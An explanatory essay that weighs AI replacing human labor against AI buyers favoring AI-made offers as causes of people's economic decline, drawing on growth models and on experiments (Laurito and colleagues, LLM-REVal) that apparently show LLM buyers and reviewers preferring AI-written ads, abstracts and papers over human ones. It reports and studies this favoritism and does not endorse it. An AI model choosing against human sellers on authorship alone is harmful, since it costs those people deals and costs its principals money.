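# AI bias toward AI counterparts and the replacement of human labor: two ways people could lose economic ground

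## How bias and replacement differ in a single deal

People can lose economic ground to artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. AI may do the work that people used to sell, either better or for less money. Or the AI systems that buy, hire and select may favor other AI systems and offers written by AI, so that people lose deals even when their work is just as good. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a person ends up without the deal.

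Suppose a publisher needs a manual translated into Spanish and receives two offers, one from a freelance translator and one from a company that sells unedited AI translations. The publisher's purchasing software, also an AI system, compares the offers and recommends the company, and the translator learns only that the job went to another bidder.

Software of this kind usually runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to read and write language, and that people can use to judge, choose and negotiate. Developers first train it to predict the next word, then train it further toward answers that human raters prefer. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this leaves its goals unclear even to its makers: "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, buying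 or negotiating, for a person, for a firm or on its own account. An early example was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. In what follows, an AI buyer is any AI system that chooses between offers of goods or work, or between applicants, whether or not a person signs off on the choice. The counterpart is whoever is on the other side of the deal.

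### The choice rule

Suppose the buyer can put a dollar figure on everything that matters. Let *v* be what the work is worth to the buyer, *p* its price, and *t* the real cost in time, checking and risk of dealing with that counterpart. A sensible buyer takes the offer with the highest *v − p − t*. A biased AI buyer makes the same calculation but adds an amount *b* to any AI offer. This notation is not standard in the literature and serves only to distinguish the mechanisms.

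Write H for the human offer and A for the AI offer. The person wins only if

*v*(H) − *p*(H) − *t*(H) > *v*(A) − *p*(A) − *t*(A) + *b*

and moving the terms around gives the highest price the person can ask:

*p*(H) < *p*(A) + [*v*(H) − *v*(A)] − [*t*(H) − *t*(A)] − *b*

The most a person can charge and still win the deal is the AI supplier's price, plus however much more the person's work is worth than the AI's, minus the extra cost of dealing with a person, minus the buyer's bias. A person can lose the deal because AI does the work better or more cheaply, because dealing with people really does cost more, or because the buyer is biased.

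Now put numbers in. Both translations are worth 100 dollars to the publisher and dealing costs are equal.

| AI supplier's price | Bias *b* | The person must ask less than |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |

If the translator and the AI both ask 60 dollars and the bias *b* is 5, the translator loses the deal and would have to ask less than 55 to win it. If the AI's price then drops to 6, the translator's ceiling falls to 1 dollar with the bias, or 6 without it. The price drop lowers the ceiling by 54 dollars, and the bias lowers it by 5.

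The effect of the bias depends largely on the lowest fee the translator will accept, so we can't conclude that it is a tenth as important. Someone who needs at least 40 dollars can still get the job when the AI price is 60, and the bias only lowers their fee by up to 5 dollars. At an AI price of 6, the same person is out of the market with or without the bias. Someone who needs 57 dollars could get the job at an AI price of 60 without the bias, but would lose it with the bias. The comparison also depends on whether *b* stays fixed as prices fall. Five dollars is a twelfth of 60 and five sixths of 6, but a preference that worked like a percentage would shrink to 50 cents at the lower price.

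### Better, cheaper or easier to deal with

Labor substitution happens when AI takes over work that people did because it does that work better or more cheaply. The idea is much older than LLMs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, break production into tasks. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing, and each of these can go to people or to capital, in which they include software. Automation lets capital take over tasks that people performed. In their model, firms hand over those tasks because that makes production cheaper, and nobody has a preference about who or what does the work.

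Acemoglu and Restrepo add that a machine need not be much better than the worker to displace them. Under the choice rule, if the translator asks 60, the publisher picks the AI at 59 just as it would at 6, though it saves one dollar instead of 54. How far the price can fall depends on the AI price, *c*, at which AI can supply work of a given quality. Competition among AI suppliers would tend to push *p*(A) down toward *c*.

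The dealing cost *t* comes from a different branch of economics, the study of transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues include among these the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. They expect AI agents to greatly reduce these costs, partly because an agent is limited by computing capacity rather than hours in the day, so it can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. They also expect websites to offer agents fast, data-rich channels alongside the ordinary pages for people. An AI buyer that can settle terms with another agent in seconds may then face a real added cost in dealing with a human translator who takes hours to reply.

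The difference can also favor the human supplier. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists model error, protocol failure, gaps in the audit trail and the burden of human override among the frictions of automated trade. If a publisher has to pay an editor to check every AI translation, *t* is higher for the AI supplier, which helps the human translator.

In practice *t* and *b* are hard to tell apart. If the publisher's software has no bias but dealing with the translator costs 5 dollars more, the translator must again ask less than 55, exactly as with a bias of 5. Aigner and Cain (1977) warned in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that one can always explain discrimination away by attaching a cost to some trait of the group. The only way to avoid this mistake is to measure the cost separately, in hours of checking or dollars of damage, before attributing the outcome to it.

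*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an experiment, Magentic Marketplace, in which AI shopping agents favored the first proposal they received so heavily that a quick response was worth 10 to 30 times as much as quality. If the publisher goes to press tonight, a slow reply is a real disadvantage and belongs in *t*. If the manual is due next month, an hour's delay doesn't matter, and a buyer that still takes the first offer is making a mistake. That mistake favors whoever answers first, whether AI or human. Where the AI supplier regularly answers first, the mistake will look just like *b* in the record of deals.

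### Bias as a taste and bias as a belief

AI-favoring bias is an AI buyer's preference for an AI counterpart or an AI-made offer that value, price and dealing cost do not explain. It can be stated in dollars, following Gary Becker, the economist who brought discrimination into economics in the 1950s. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalls how "discrimination coefficients" let him drop the assumption that employers look only at productivity and customers only at the product. In his example, a customer who would rather not deal with a black car salesman acts as if the car cost more. Acting on such a preference also costs the person who holds it money. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation quotes a 1993 remark of Becker's to the effect that an employer who passes over an equally productive and cheaper worker loses money every time.

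When an AI buyer favors AI sellers, the person or company it buys for pays for the bias. Aigner and Cain note that a taste for discrimination is supposed to give the discriminator some psychic gain in exchange for the money it costs. A publisher whose software turns down the translator at $56 and buys from the AI company at $60 loses $4 without any gain, psychic or otherwise.

Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination, and *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) gives the standard definitions. In taste-based discrimination, the employer dislikes a group and so values its members less than equally productive people outside it. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but cannot observe it directly, and so uses group membership as a clue.

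The statistical version has a simple formula, which Aigner and Cain take from the economist Edmund Phelps. The employer sees a test score, which measures true skill with some error, and predicts skill as a weighted average:

predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × individual score

The weight γ is the reliability of the test, which is the variance of true skill divided by the variance of the score. If the test is perfect, γ = 1 and group membership doesn't affect the employer's estimate. The less reliable the test, the more the employer relies on group membership.

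In the translator's case, the score could be a sample page. Suppose the page suggests a translation worth 100 dollars, γ is 0.8, and the AI buyer believes that human translations are worth 75 dollars on average and AI translations 100. The buyer then values the human offer at 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 100 = 95 dollars and an AI offer with an equally good sample at 100, so the translator is 5 dollars behind before anyone mentions a price.

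Those 5 dollars count as bias only if the belief is false. If human translations do average 75, the buyer's forecast is sound and the gap belongs in *v*, though this is hard on a translator whose own work is worth 100. If they average 100, the gap is an error. Aigner and Cain observe that a persistent error of this kind has the same effect in the analysis as a taste for discrimination, since both create a gap between what a worker is worth and the value the employer acts on. A single *b* can therefore stand for either a dislike or a false belief. The two may still need different remedies, because better evidence might correct a false belief.

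Some people can lose even when the group averages are the same. Suppose human and AI translations both average 80, but the buyer judges human writing less reliably, so γ is 0.6 for human samples and 0.9 for AI samples. If a human sample and an AI sample both look worth 100, the buyer values the human one at 92 and the AI one at 98. If both look worth 60, the buyer values the human one at 68 and the AI one at 62. The best human sellers therefore lose, while the weakest gain.

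An LLM's "tastes" need only mean regularities in its choices, and even these may be unreliable. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which LLMs choose like textbook economic agents, but also work that doubts whether their preferences are stable. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which tested LLMs on product ads, paper abstracts and film summaries, defines discrimination as a consequential pattern of choice that tracks who the candidates are without tracking anything else relevant to the choice. This definition leaves the cause open. The LLM could simply prefer AI authorship, or it could make a faulty inference, a kind of halo effect in which AI-style prose makes the product itself seem better. Since the paper treats prose as the trigger, *b* can attach to the offer as well as the supplier, so a human translator who has an LLM write the pitch might also benefit from it.

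### How closely AI buyers follow the rule

Real AI buyers don't follow the rule exactly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports randomized trials in which researchers shuffled products around the page and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The agents responded to price and ratings, consistent with the rule, but a product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices, in different directions for different models.

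The logit model, which that study also used, is a common way to allow for such noise. It turns the gap between two offers into a probability. If the AI offer leads by *g* dollars and *s* measures how noisy the buyer is, the person wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*g*/*s*)). When the AI offer leads by 5 dollars, the translator still gets 44 percent of such jobs from a noisy buyer (*s* = 20), but less than 1 percent from a precise one (*s* = 1).

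The available evidence puts AI buyers nearer the precise end, at least on single cues. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares AI agents with people facing the same consumer choices. A lower price made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to pick a product, but made Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 93.2 points more likely to pick it. A better rating made people 5 points more likely to pick a product and OpenAI's o4 Mini 81.2 points more likely. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. When a buyer is this sensitive, a small difference makes the outcome nearly certain. A translator who charges a dollar too much loses almost every time, and so does one who faces a bias of a dollar on otherwise equal terms. But the translator who faces the bias should also win almost every time by undercutting the AI by slightly more than *b*.

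### Three senses of decline

"Losing economic ground" can mean earning less, receiving a smaller part of what the economy produces, or losing standing, which here means being chosen less often and knowing fewer partners. One can happen without the others. Acemoglu and Restrepo write total pay as value added times the labor share, the part of income that goes to people for their work. In an economy that produces 100 with a labor share of 60 percent, workers get 60. If output grows to 400 and the share falls to 20 percent, they get 80, so they are richer even though their share is much smaller. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives an extreme case in which average wages end up higher than before while the labor share goes to zero. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay well off but lose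 economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs.

Replacing human labor most directly affects income and the labor share. It can also lower people's standing, because they win fewer deals. Laurito and colleagues accept that AI agents might come to trade mainly with each other even if they have no bias.

In a single deal, bias costs a person at most *b* if they can keep the job by cutting their price, and the whole fee if they can't. It lowers the labor share only to the extent that the lost work goes to AI suppliers, whose income goes mostly to the owners of machines. Even a tiny *b* can greatly affect people's standing, because it tips every deal between otherwise equal offers the same way. A real difference in dealing cost has the same effect.

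Losing standing also tends to lead to further losses. Laurito and colleagues describe several ways this can happen: people who lose deals have less access to capital, AI agents that deal with one another form networks without people, and the resulting gaps give later buyers an accurate statistical reason to choose against people. Becker mentions another from research on human minorities, who may invest less in skills when they expect employers to doubt them, which makes the doubt accurate. Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020), in *Race Discrimination*, think economists have generally missed how disparities and discrimination sustain each other. A bias that began as a mistake could thus become a true belief and move from *b* into *v*.

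Becker shows that two completely segregated economies with the same mix of skills and constant returns to scale would have equal wages, however much one group wanted to avoid the other. By that logic, people whom AI buyers shunned could trade among themselves and keep their incomes. But the result requires both sides to have the same skills, and enough of them, and by assumption that condition fails when AI replaces human labor.

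## The case that replacement of labor is the main cause

People could lose most of their economic weight even if every AI buyer were fair, with *b* at zero in every deal. The most fully worked-out argument for this is Restrepo's model, in which average wages can rise while the labor share goes to zero. Restrepo, who has sat on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025, assumes competitive markets, in which every worker and machine earns what it adds to output.

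### When compute can do any job

The model assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and that compute, the computing capacity that AI runs on, then grows without limit. Restrepo defines AGI in economic terms, as AI that can do every kind of work people do with a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of compute, controlling machines if necessary. Restrepo accepts that a therapist's human touch may be hard to copy, but argues that an AI therapist that knew the patient perfectly and never got tired could make up for it, so the work would just require a lot of compute.

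Write α for the compute that matches one hour of human work. The total amount of any kind of work is then

work done = human hours + compute ÷ α

If α is 5 for translation, five units of compute turn out as much as a translator does in an hour.

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if keeping the amount of it fixed would either stop output from growing indefinitely or make the work's value rise without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping public order. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples, and suspects academic economics is another.

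In the long run, compute moves into every kind of bottleneck work. Compute can do every kind of work, so spreading it evenly across them all makes output grow at least in proportion to compute, without a ceiling. Suppose that only people run power stations, and that this work is a bottleneck. The number of people is limited, so the amount of this work stops growing. Since output can keep growing, an extra hour at the power station becomes more and more valuable. Eventually that hour is worth more than the compute that could replace it, and firms move compute there. People may keep working at the power station alongside AI, and some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

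### What an hour of work is worth

Once compute can do a job, an hour of human labor in that job is worth the compute it saves. If a unit of compute costs 4 dollars and an hour of translation takes 5 units (α = 5), that hour is worth 20 dollars. The 4 dollars reflect what the compute could earn in its next best use, which Restrepo calls its opportunity cost. The 20 dollars are the AI price *c*, and also the most a translator can charge if quality and dealing costs are equal and there is no bias. A translator who can also review contracts, where an hour's work would take 8 units of compute, would earn more doing that, at 32 dollars an hour. In supplementary work that stays with people, pay is below the cost of the compute that could replace them, because firms would switch to compute at any higher wage.

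In the basic model the price of compute eventually settles at a constant, and wages settle with it. When compute does every kind of bottleneck work, doubling all resources doubles output, so each further unit adds as much as the one before. If all work is a bottleneck, the whole economy reduces to

output = *A* × (compute + human work measured in compute)

where *A* is what one unit of compute adds. This is a sharp break with the past. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, describes the older relationship with hammers and hands: hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, and more hammers make each hand more valuable. Growth in capital therefore pulled wages up. In Restrepo's formula people and compute simply add together, and more compute does nothing for the value of an hour's work.

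Suppose labor contributes 10 units of output and compute contributes 90, so labor's share is 10 percent. If compute's contribution grows to 990 while labor's stays at 10, labor's share falls to 1 percent, although no worker's wage has changed.

If biased buyers in this economy stopped buying from people entirely, people would lose at most another 1 percent of total income, and the fall from 10 percent to 1 percent happened without these buyers. This is the main reason to think replacement matters more. It is less comforting for people who live on wages, because the 10 units they could still lose may be all they have.

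Restrepo's figures for computing power suggest that labor's share could eventually fall close to zero. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, and one estimate of the long-run maximum is 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would be a negligible fraction of that maximum. But that limit may be distant. Eight billion brains perform at least 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, so if AI needed as much computation as a brain does, compute would have to grow about 80,000-fold before labor's share fell even to half. If AI were more efficient than that, the share would reach half sooner.

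In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Philip Trammell finds that labor's share of income also vanishes in every canonical model of automation and growth, if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, set out the conditions under which labor's share of income goes to zero. People must be able to accumulate machines without limit, which they can't do with their own skills. Automation must be feasible in every sector, robots must be able to help make more robots, and people must be patient enough to keep investing. Rising incomes must also not shift spending toward things that only people make. Labor can keep a positive share if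 any of these conditions fails. Ray and Mookherjee find that wages can still grow without bound even when all of them hold.

The models' predictions are therefore more consistent for labor's share of income than for wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that, in the nearer future, further automation would lower the labor share in the United States and raise average wages, though pay could fall in some sectors.

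### Whether workers end up better off

Restrepo argues that workers as a group gain from AGI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI. They would produce what they did before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so this move can't increase the total. The workers must therefore add at least as much in the AGI economy as they did in the old one, and since pay equals what they add, total wages must be at least as high.

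Restrepo's argument compares an AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. In *Discussion*, a response to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that the benefit to workers of going from there to full automation is "much less assured." They cite research by Thompson and David Autor, which found that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also doubt that workers would keep earning what they add to output if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

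Restrepo's own account of the transition supports the first of these worries. While AI can do everything in a growing economy except one bottleneck task, the people who do that task earn a premium for being scarce. If AI can't do the task because the necessary algorithms don't exist yet, the premium vanishes as soon as AI learns it, and pay drops to the value of the compute their work saves. If the obstacle is a shortage of compute, adoption is gradual and total wages rise throughout, although pay still falls at times for particular groups of workers. So a person's wage can fall far below its peak even if average wages end up higher than they started.

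The no-AGI zone would also have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy, and Restrepo concedes that the argument then no longer holds for wages alone. The combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, which helps people who own land.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) builds the pessimistic case on this point. Suppose output depends on labor, capital and a fixed amount of land, and that a 1 percent increase in both labor and capital raises output by 0.9 percent. If AI workers and machines multiply the economy's labor and capital a thousandfold, output rises only about 500-fold, so each worker adds half as much as before and wages halve. Technology would have to double productivity to make up for it. Barnett expects innovation to offset the fall for some years but not forever, since technology must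 eventually approach physical limits. Competition would then push pay toward the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses, without deriving the odds from the model, that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds concern only wages, and people with dividends or government support could still live well.

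Wages could also collapse while people are still better at the work itself. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which AI becomes better at coordinating while people keep their advantage in skill. Adding people to an AI firm improves the work but makes the firm harder to coordinate, a problem that grows with the firm's size. Once AI coordination passes a threshold, big AI firms undercut human firms, human employers disappear, and wages fall to whatever people can get outside the market. In the choice rule, they lose through *t*. An observer who saw only that skilled people had stopped getting work could easily mistake this for bias.

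### What might stay with people

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace everything. They give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are what spectators pay to see. Restrepo responds to this kind of example in *We Won't Be Missed*, the slides for a conference talk. He argues that human sport has to compete with AI entertainment and that its value depends heavily on culture. For example, Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor in Colombia. Even if everyone came to value some human art without limit, only a select few would earn growing wages from it.

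The athletes may not matter much to the overall result. Thompson and colleagues show that growth can continue indefinitely even if AGI can't do every task, as long as growth in the tasks AI can do is enough for output to grow. If the value of the remaining human work has a ceiling, labor's share still tends to zero.

A more serious challenge is that people change what they buy as they get richer. Restrepo combines production and consumption in one formula and assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles the value people get. Thompson and colleagues point to ample evidence against this, since rising incomes have shifted demand toward health care, education and entertainment. If people with very high incomes spent a growing share of their money on human company or human craft, one of Ray and Mookherjee's conditions would fail, and labor could keep a substantial share of total income. Nobody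 yet knows whether these people would still prefer a human teacher or nurse if AI were better at the job.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the limit is instead verification. The cost of doing work with AI falls quickly, but the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. Verification therefore becomes scarce, and people who can verify AI's work or take responsibility for it earn more. This contradicts Restrepo's premise only if no finite amount of compute can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. But they don't expect the people who do the checking to be secure, because automating junior jobs removes the training that produces future experts, and senior experts help train their own replacements when they turn what they know into data.

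Thompson and colleagues also question how soon the limit would arrive. Compute has grown partly because chips became cheaper and faster, but this progress has slowed. By their figures, microprocessor performance improved 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 and only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, although the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If AI remained too expensive for many tasks, firms might never find it worthwhile to build the compute the model assumes.

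Their evidence on AI's abilities is out of date. They cited a best AI score of 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, as a sign that some tasks might need vastly more compute, but later AI systems have scored well above that. The objection about cost and chip supply doesn't depend on that score. The hosts of the economics podcast Empiricrafting, who discussed Restrepo's paper, thought that human supplementary work would probably keep labor's share above zero for centuries. One of them gave a 71 percent chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today, and the other gave no view.

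### From lost income to lost influence

Restrepo's result concerns income from work, but people could also receive income from owning compute. If that ownership were spread widely, people could receive nearly all of the economy's income even with a labor share close to zero. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would still lose something important.

The argument starts from the fact that people are now both the main workers and the main customers. A coffee drinker can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because the drinker also earns money, mostly by doing useful work. The economy serves people because they earn the money that firms want, even if nobody intends it to. When AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and unless governments or owners redistribute it on an unprecedented scale, firms have less reason to make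 what most people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of more compute, while a person takes years to train. Firms that keep humans closely involved in decisions will fall behind those that don't. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions also make hiring a person more expensive, and they mostly don't apply to AI. Under the choice rule, these added costs raise the price a human seller has to charge, even though the buyer has no preference between people and AI. When workers and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in it, which makes people less able to compete even before AI arrives.

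Under relative disempowerment, economic growth could look strong while a growing share of the economy went into data centers and projects with little connection to what people want. Under absolute disempowerment, AI firms could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities expensive while entertainment and other products of cheap computation became abundant. Suppliers might also stop providing goods and infrastructure that people need, because human customers no longer had enough money to support them.

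Some of this goes well beyond Restrepo's model, in which output always has value to people. Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives and scenarios without estimating how likely or how fast they are, and the worst scenarios occur only if governments also fail to protect people's access to basic resources. They mention that AI may come to choose a firm's hires and suppliers, which would further weaken human influence, but their economic argument doesn't require these systems to prefer AI.

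### Comparative advantage

Many economists answer predictions of this kind with David Ricardo's nineteenth-century idea of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output to do that task than other producers would. Even someone who is worse than everyone at everything has a comparative advantage in something, so both sides gain if they specialize and trade.

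The economist Noah Smith applies this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post on the blog Noahpinion that he republished in 2026. Suppose some amount of compute can provide an hour's medical appointment worth 1,000 dollars, while a human doctor can provide one worth 200. If the same compute could do 2,000 dollars' worth of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would produce 1,000 dollars less, so the AI should do the engineering and the doctor should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. Smith argues that people could therefore keep well-paid jobs, since compute is always finite and people don't need any to think.

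The doctor's pay depends on what the compute can earn elsewhere. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that the amount needed for an AI appointment costs only 500 dollars. If it takes five appointments with the doctor to replace one with the AI, the doctor can charge at most a fifth of that, or 100 dollars. If the compute costs 50 dollars, the doctor can charge at most 10. In both cases the doctor still has a comparative advantage and still has work. Barnett argues more generally that comparative advantage is consistent with wages too low to buy food. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 essay, adds that it doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who gets the gains.

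Even that little work may not be available. A patient who wants only one appointment can't combine five human ones. By the choice rule, when AI care worth 1,000 dollars costs 500, human care worth 200 has to cost less than minus 300 to compete, so the doctor would have to pay the patient to come. In the 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit argues that once human labor is worth very little, ordinary frictions such as people's slowness compared with machines can make it not worth hiring at any wage. Kulveit also points out that comparative advantage depends on a person being unable to do two jobs at once, whereas a firm can start another copy of an AI. Using AI for medicine then costs only as much as running one more copy.

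Smith replies that cheap compute can't defeat the argument, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for AI, which keeps raising AI's opportunity cost. In Restrepo's basic model, however, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research and technology keeps improving. Better technology there multiplies the value of both compute and human work, and the formula for output implies that wages rise along with technology. Smith could therefore be right about pay, but labor's share would still go to zero because the amount of compute also grows.

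Restrepo also explains why specialization breaks down in the long run. Suppose AI made only bread and people made only wine. As compute grew, the supply of bread would keep growing while the supply of wine stayed the same. Nobody would want that, so AI would begin making wine too. Ricardo's theory allows for this, since a large enough country can produce both goods and set their relative price.

Smith's own doubts are about resources that people and AI both need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made it more profitable to use the city land and human effort that went into keeping horses for other things. Demand from AI could likewise raise the price of energy until people couldn't afford it. Smith thinks this unlikely, partly because the high cost of chip factories may limit compute first, and partly because governments would probably step in. In the 2026 introduction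 to the post, Smith favors some legal limit on the energy and land that data centers can use.

The argument from comparative advantage also depends on the other side being willing to trade. The hospital in Smith's example hires the human doctor because this frees compute for engineering. If an AI system did the hiring and avoided human doctors even when they were the better choice, the hospital would lose money and the doctor would lose the job, even if the gains from trade would have been large.

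## The case that AI preference for AI is a separate cause

Laurito and colleagues tested whether LLMs make choices roughly like those of the imaginary hospital's hiring software, which turns away good human doctors. They argue that if firms and institutions let LLMs make or recommend important choices, the LLMs may discriminate against humans as a class. This could happen even if AI does no work better or more cheaply than people. In their experiments, LLMs chose between two offers for the same item, one described by a person and the other by an LLM. A human seller could therefore lose a sale to someone offering an identical product with an AI-written ad.

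Laurito and colleagues took their design from research on discrimination between groups of people. Carlsson and Rooth, for example, sent Swedish employers identical job applications under either Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any gap in the replies had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues varied writing style instead of names, and never told the LLMs who had written what.

### Products, papers and films

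The researchers collected 109 product ads from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers with their abstracts, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five LLMs then wrote competing descriptions of the same items: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5.

For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human ad to a list of features, and the LLM wrote a new ad from the title and that list without seeing the original. For the papers, the LLM read everything except the abstract and wrote a new one. The researchers had to limit its length because otherwise the AI abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones. The film summaries match less closely because the LLM received only the title and year, so its summary could differ from the human one in content as well as style.

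The same five LLMs then saw a human-written and an AI-written description side by side and had to pick a product to recommend to a client, a paper to include in a literature review, or a film to buy. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. Thirteen research assistants, about six for each type of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written the texts. The only AI texts they judged were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

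| Item | AI writer | People chose the AI-described item | LLMs chose the AI-described item | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Products stand out because people usually preferred the human ad, while the LLMs strongly preferred the AI one. For papers and films described by GPT-4, people also leaned toward the AI text, though less than the LLMs did. For films described by GPT-3.5, people chose the AI text slightly more often than the LLMs did.

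### Why the gap counts as bias

Laurito and colleagues measure bias against a human baseline, the choices people make between the same options, so they don't treat the 89 percent itself as bias. An LLM might favor AI texts because they are better written, and good writing can be a real clue to quality. An abstract, for instance, is a sample of how the whole paper is written. The researchers reason that any real sign of quality in the prose should sway people too, so people's choices give a plausible upper limit on how much quality can explain. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61 percent of the time, so only the 17 points above that count as bias. The subtraction also removes what the researchers call "AI charisma", an appeal that AI prose might have for people and LLMs alike.

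Yu (2025) questioned this reading in a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Yu suggested that human texts may be less polished than AI ones, especially if amateurs wrote them, and that LLMs trained to imitate effective communication may prefer AI prose because it is effective. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that online sellers often hire professionals to write their ads and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They added that "effective" means little unless the audience is specified. If AI prose works better only on AI buyers, human sellers face the risk that the study set out to examine.

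That answer is convincing for the seller, who loses the sale either way, but it doesn't settle whether the buyer is making a mistake. If AI prose sets out a product's features in a form that LLMs misread less often, a buyer that favors it is avoiding a real risk, and the difference belongs in the dealing cost *t* rather than in *b*. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Laurito and colleagues admitted that LLMs might be "superhuman" shoppers that notice what people miss, though they thought bias more likely. They have a good argument for products, because the AI ads drew their facts from the human ads and so had little true information to add.

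The experiments also don't show how large the bias is in dollars, because the offers had no prices. The product prompt told the LLM to choose even if the options were more or less identical, so a very small preference could decide the choice. By the logit formula, a buyer that picks the AI offer 89 percent of the time has a bias *b* of about 2.1 times its noise *s*. A precise buyer with an *s* of 1 dollar would have a bias of about 2 dollars, which a seller could offset with a small discount, while a noisy buyer with an *s* of 20 dollars would have a bias of about 42 dollars.

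### How solid the human baseline is

The argument depends on the human ratings, which are the weakest part of the study. Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary. They recruited six assistants through an online job board, and each made dozens of choices, so the ratings mostly reflect the tastes of those six people.

Another difference is that people could say they had no preference, while the researchers pressed the LLMs to choose and left out their answers when the choice wasn't clear. For GPT-3.5's product ads, the preprint lists 94 human answers for the AI ad, 185 for the human ad and 42 with no preference. The published 29 percent is 94 out of a total of 322, which includes the "no preference" answers. Without them, the figure would be 34 percent, and the gap would shrink from 37 points to 32.

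Leaving out undecided people changes little for products, but it could matter for papers. In the preprint's counts for GPT-3.5's abstracts, it raises the share of people choosing the AI text from 46 to 53 percent, a change of 7 points when the whole published gap is only 11. The preprint called the papers result "inconclusive" because LLMs might write better abstracts than people do. The journal version added films and more LLM writers and found strong evidence of bias overall, though that description fits the product result better than the results for papers and films.

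*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between human and AI judgments. The researchers took 100 human papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had an LLM write papers on the same topics. The LLM reviewers preferred the AI paper in 66 percent of pairs and the human one in 26 percent. Human judges compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. They chose the human paper 57 percent of the time and the AI paper 33 percent.

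However, the AI papers in that simulation contained results that the LLM had predicted, because real experiments would have taken too long. The human judges therefore had good reason to prefer the human papers, and part of the gap may come from LLM reviewers failing to notice weak research. A second test by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by having an LLM reword human papers while keeping their content. After 40 percent of the polishing, the LLM reviewers' average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the 6 that a paper needed for acceptance.

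### What the LLMs were reacting to

The order of the items strongly affected some of the LLMs' choices. Llama 3.1 chose whichever product came first 73 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Because every pair ran in both orders, this bias tends to hide a preference for AI text. Laurito and colleagues describe an LLM that takes the first item 80 percent of the time and picks the AI text in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Overall, it would pick the AI text only 58 percent of the time.

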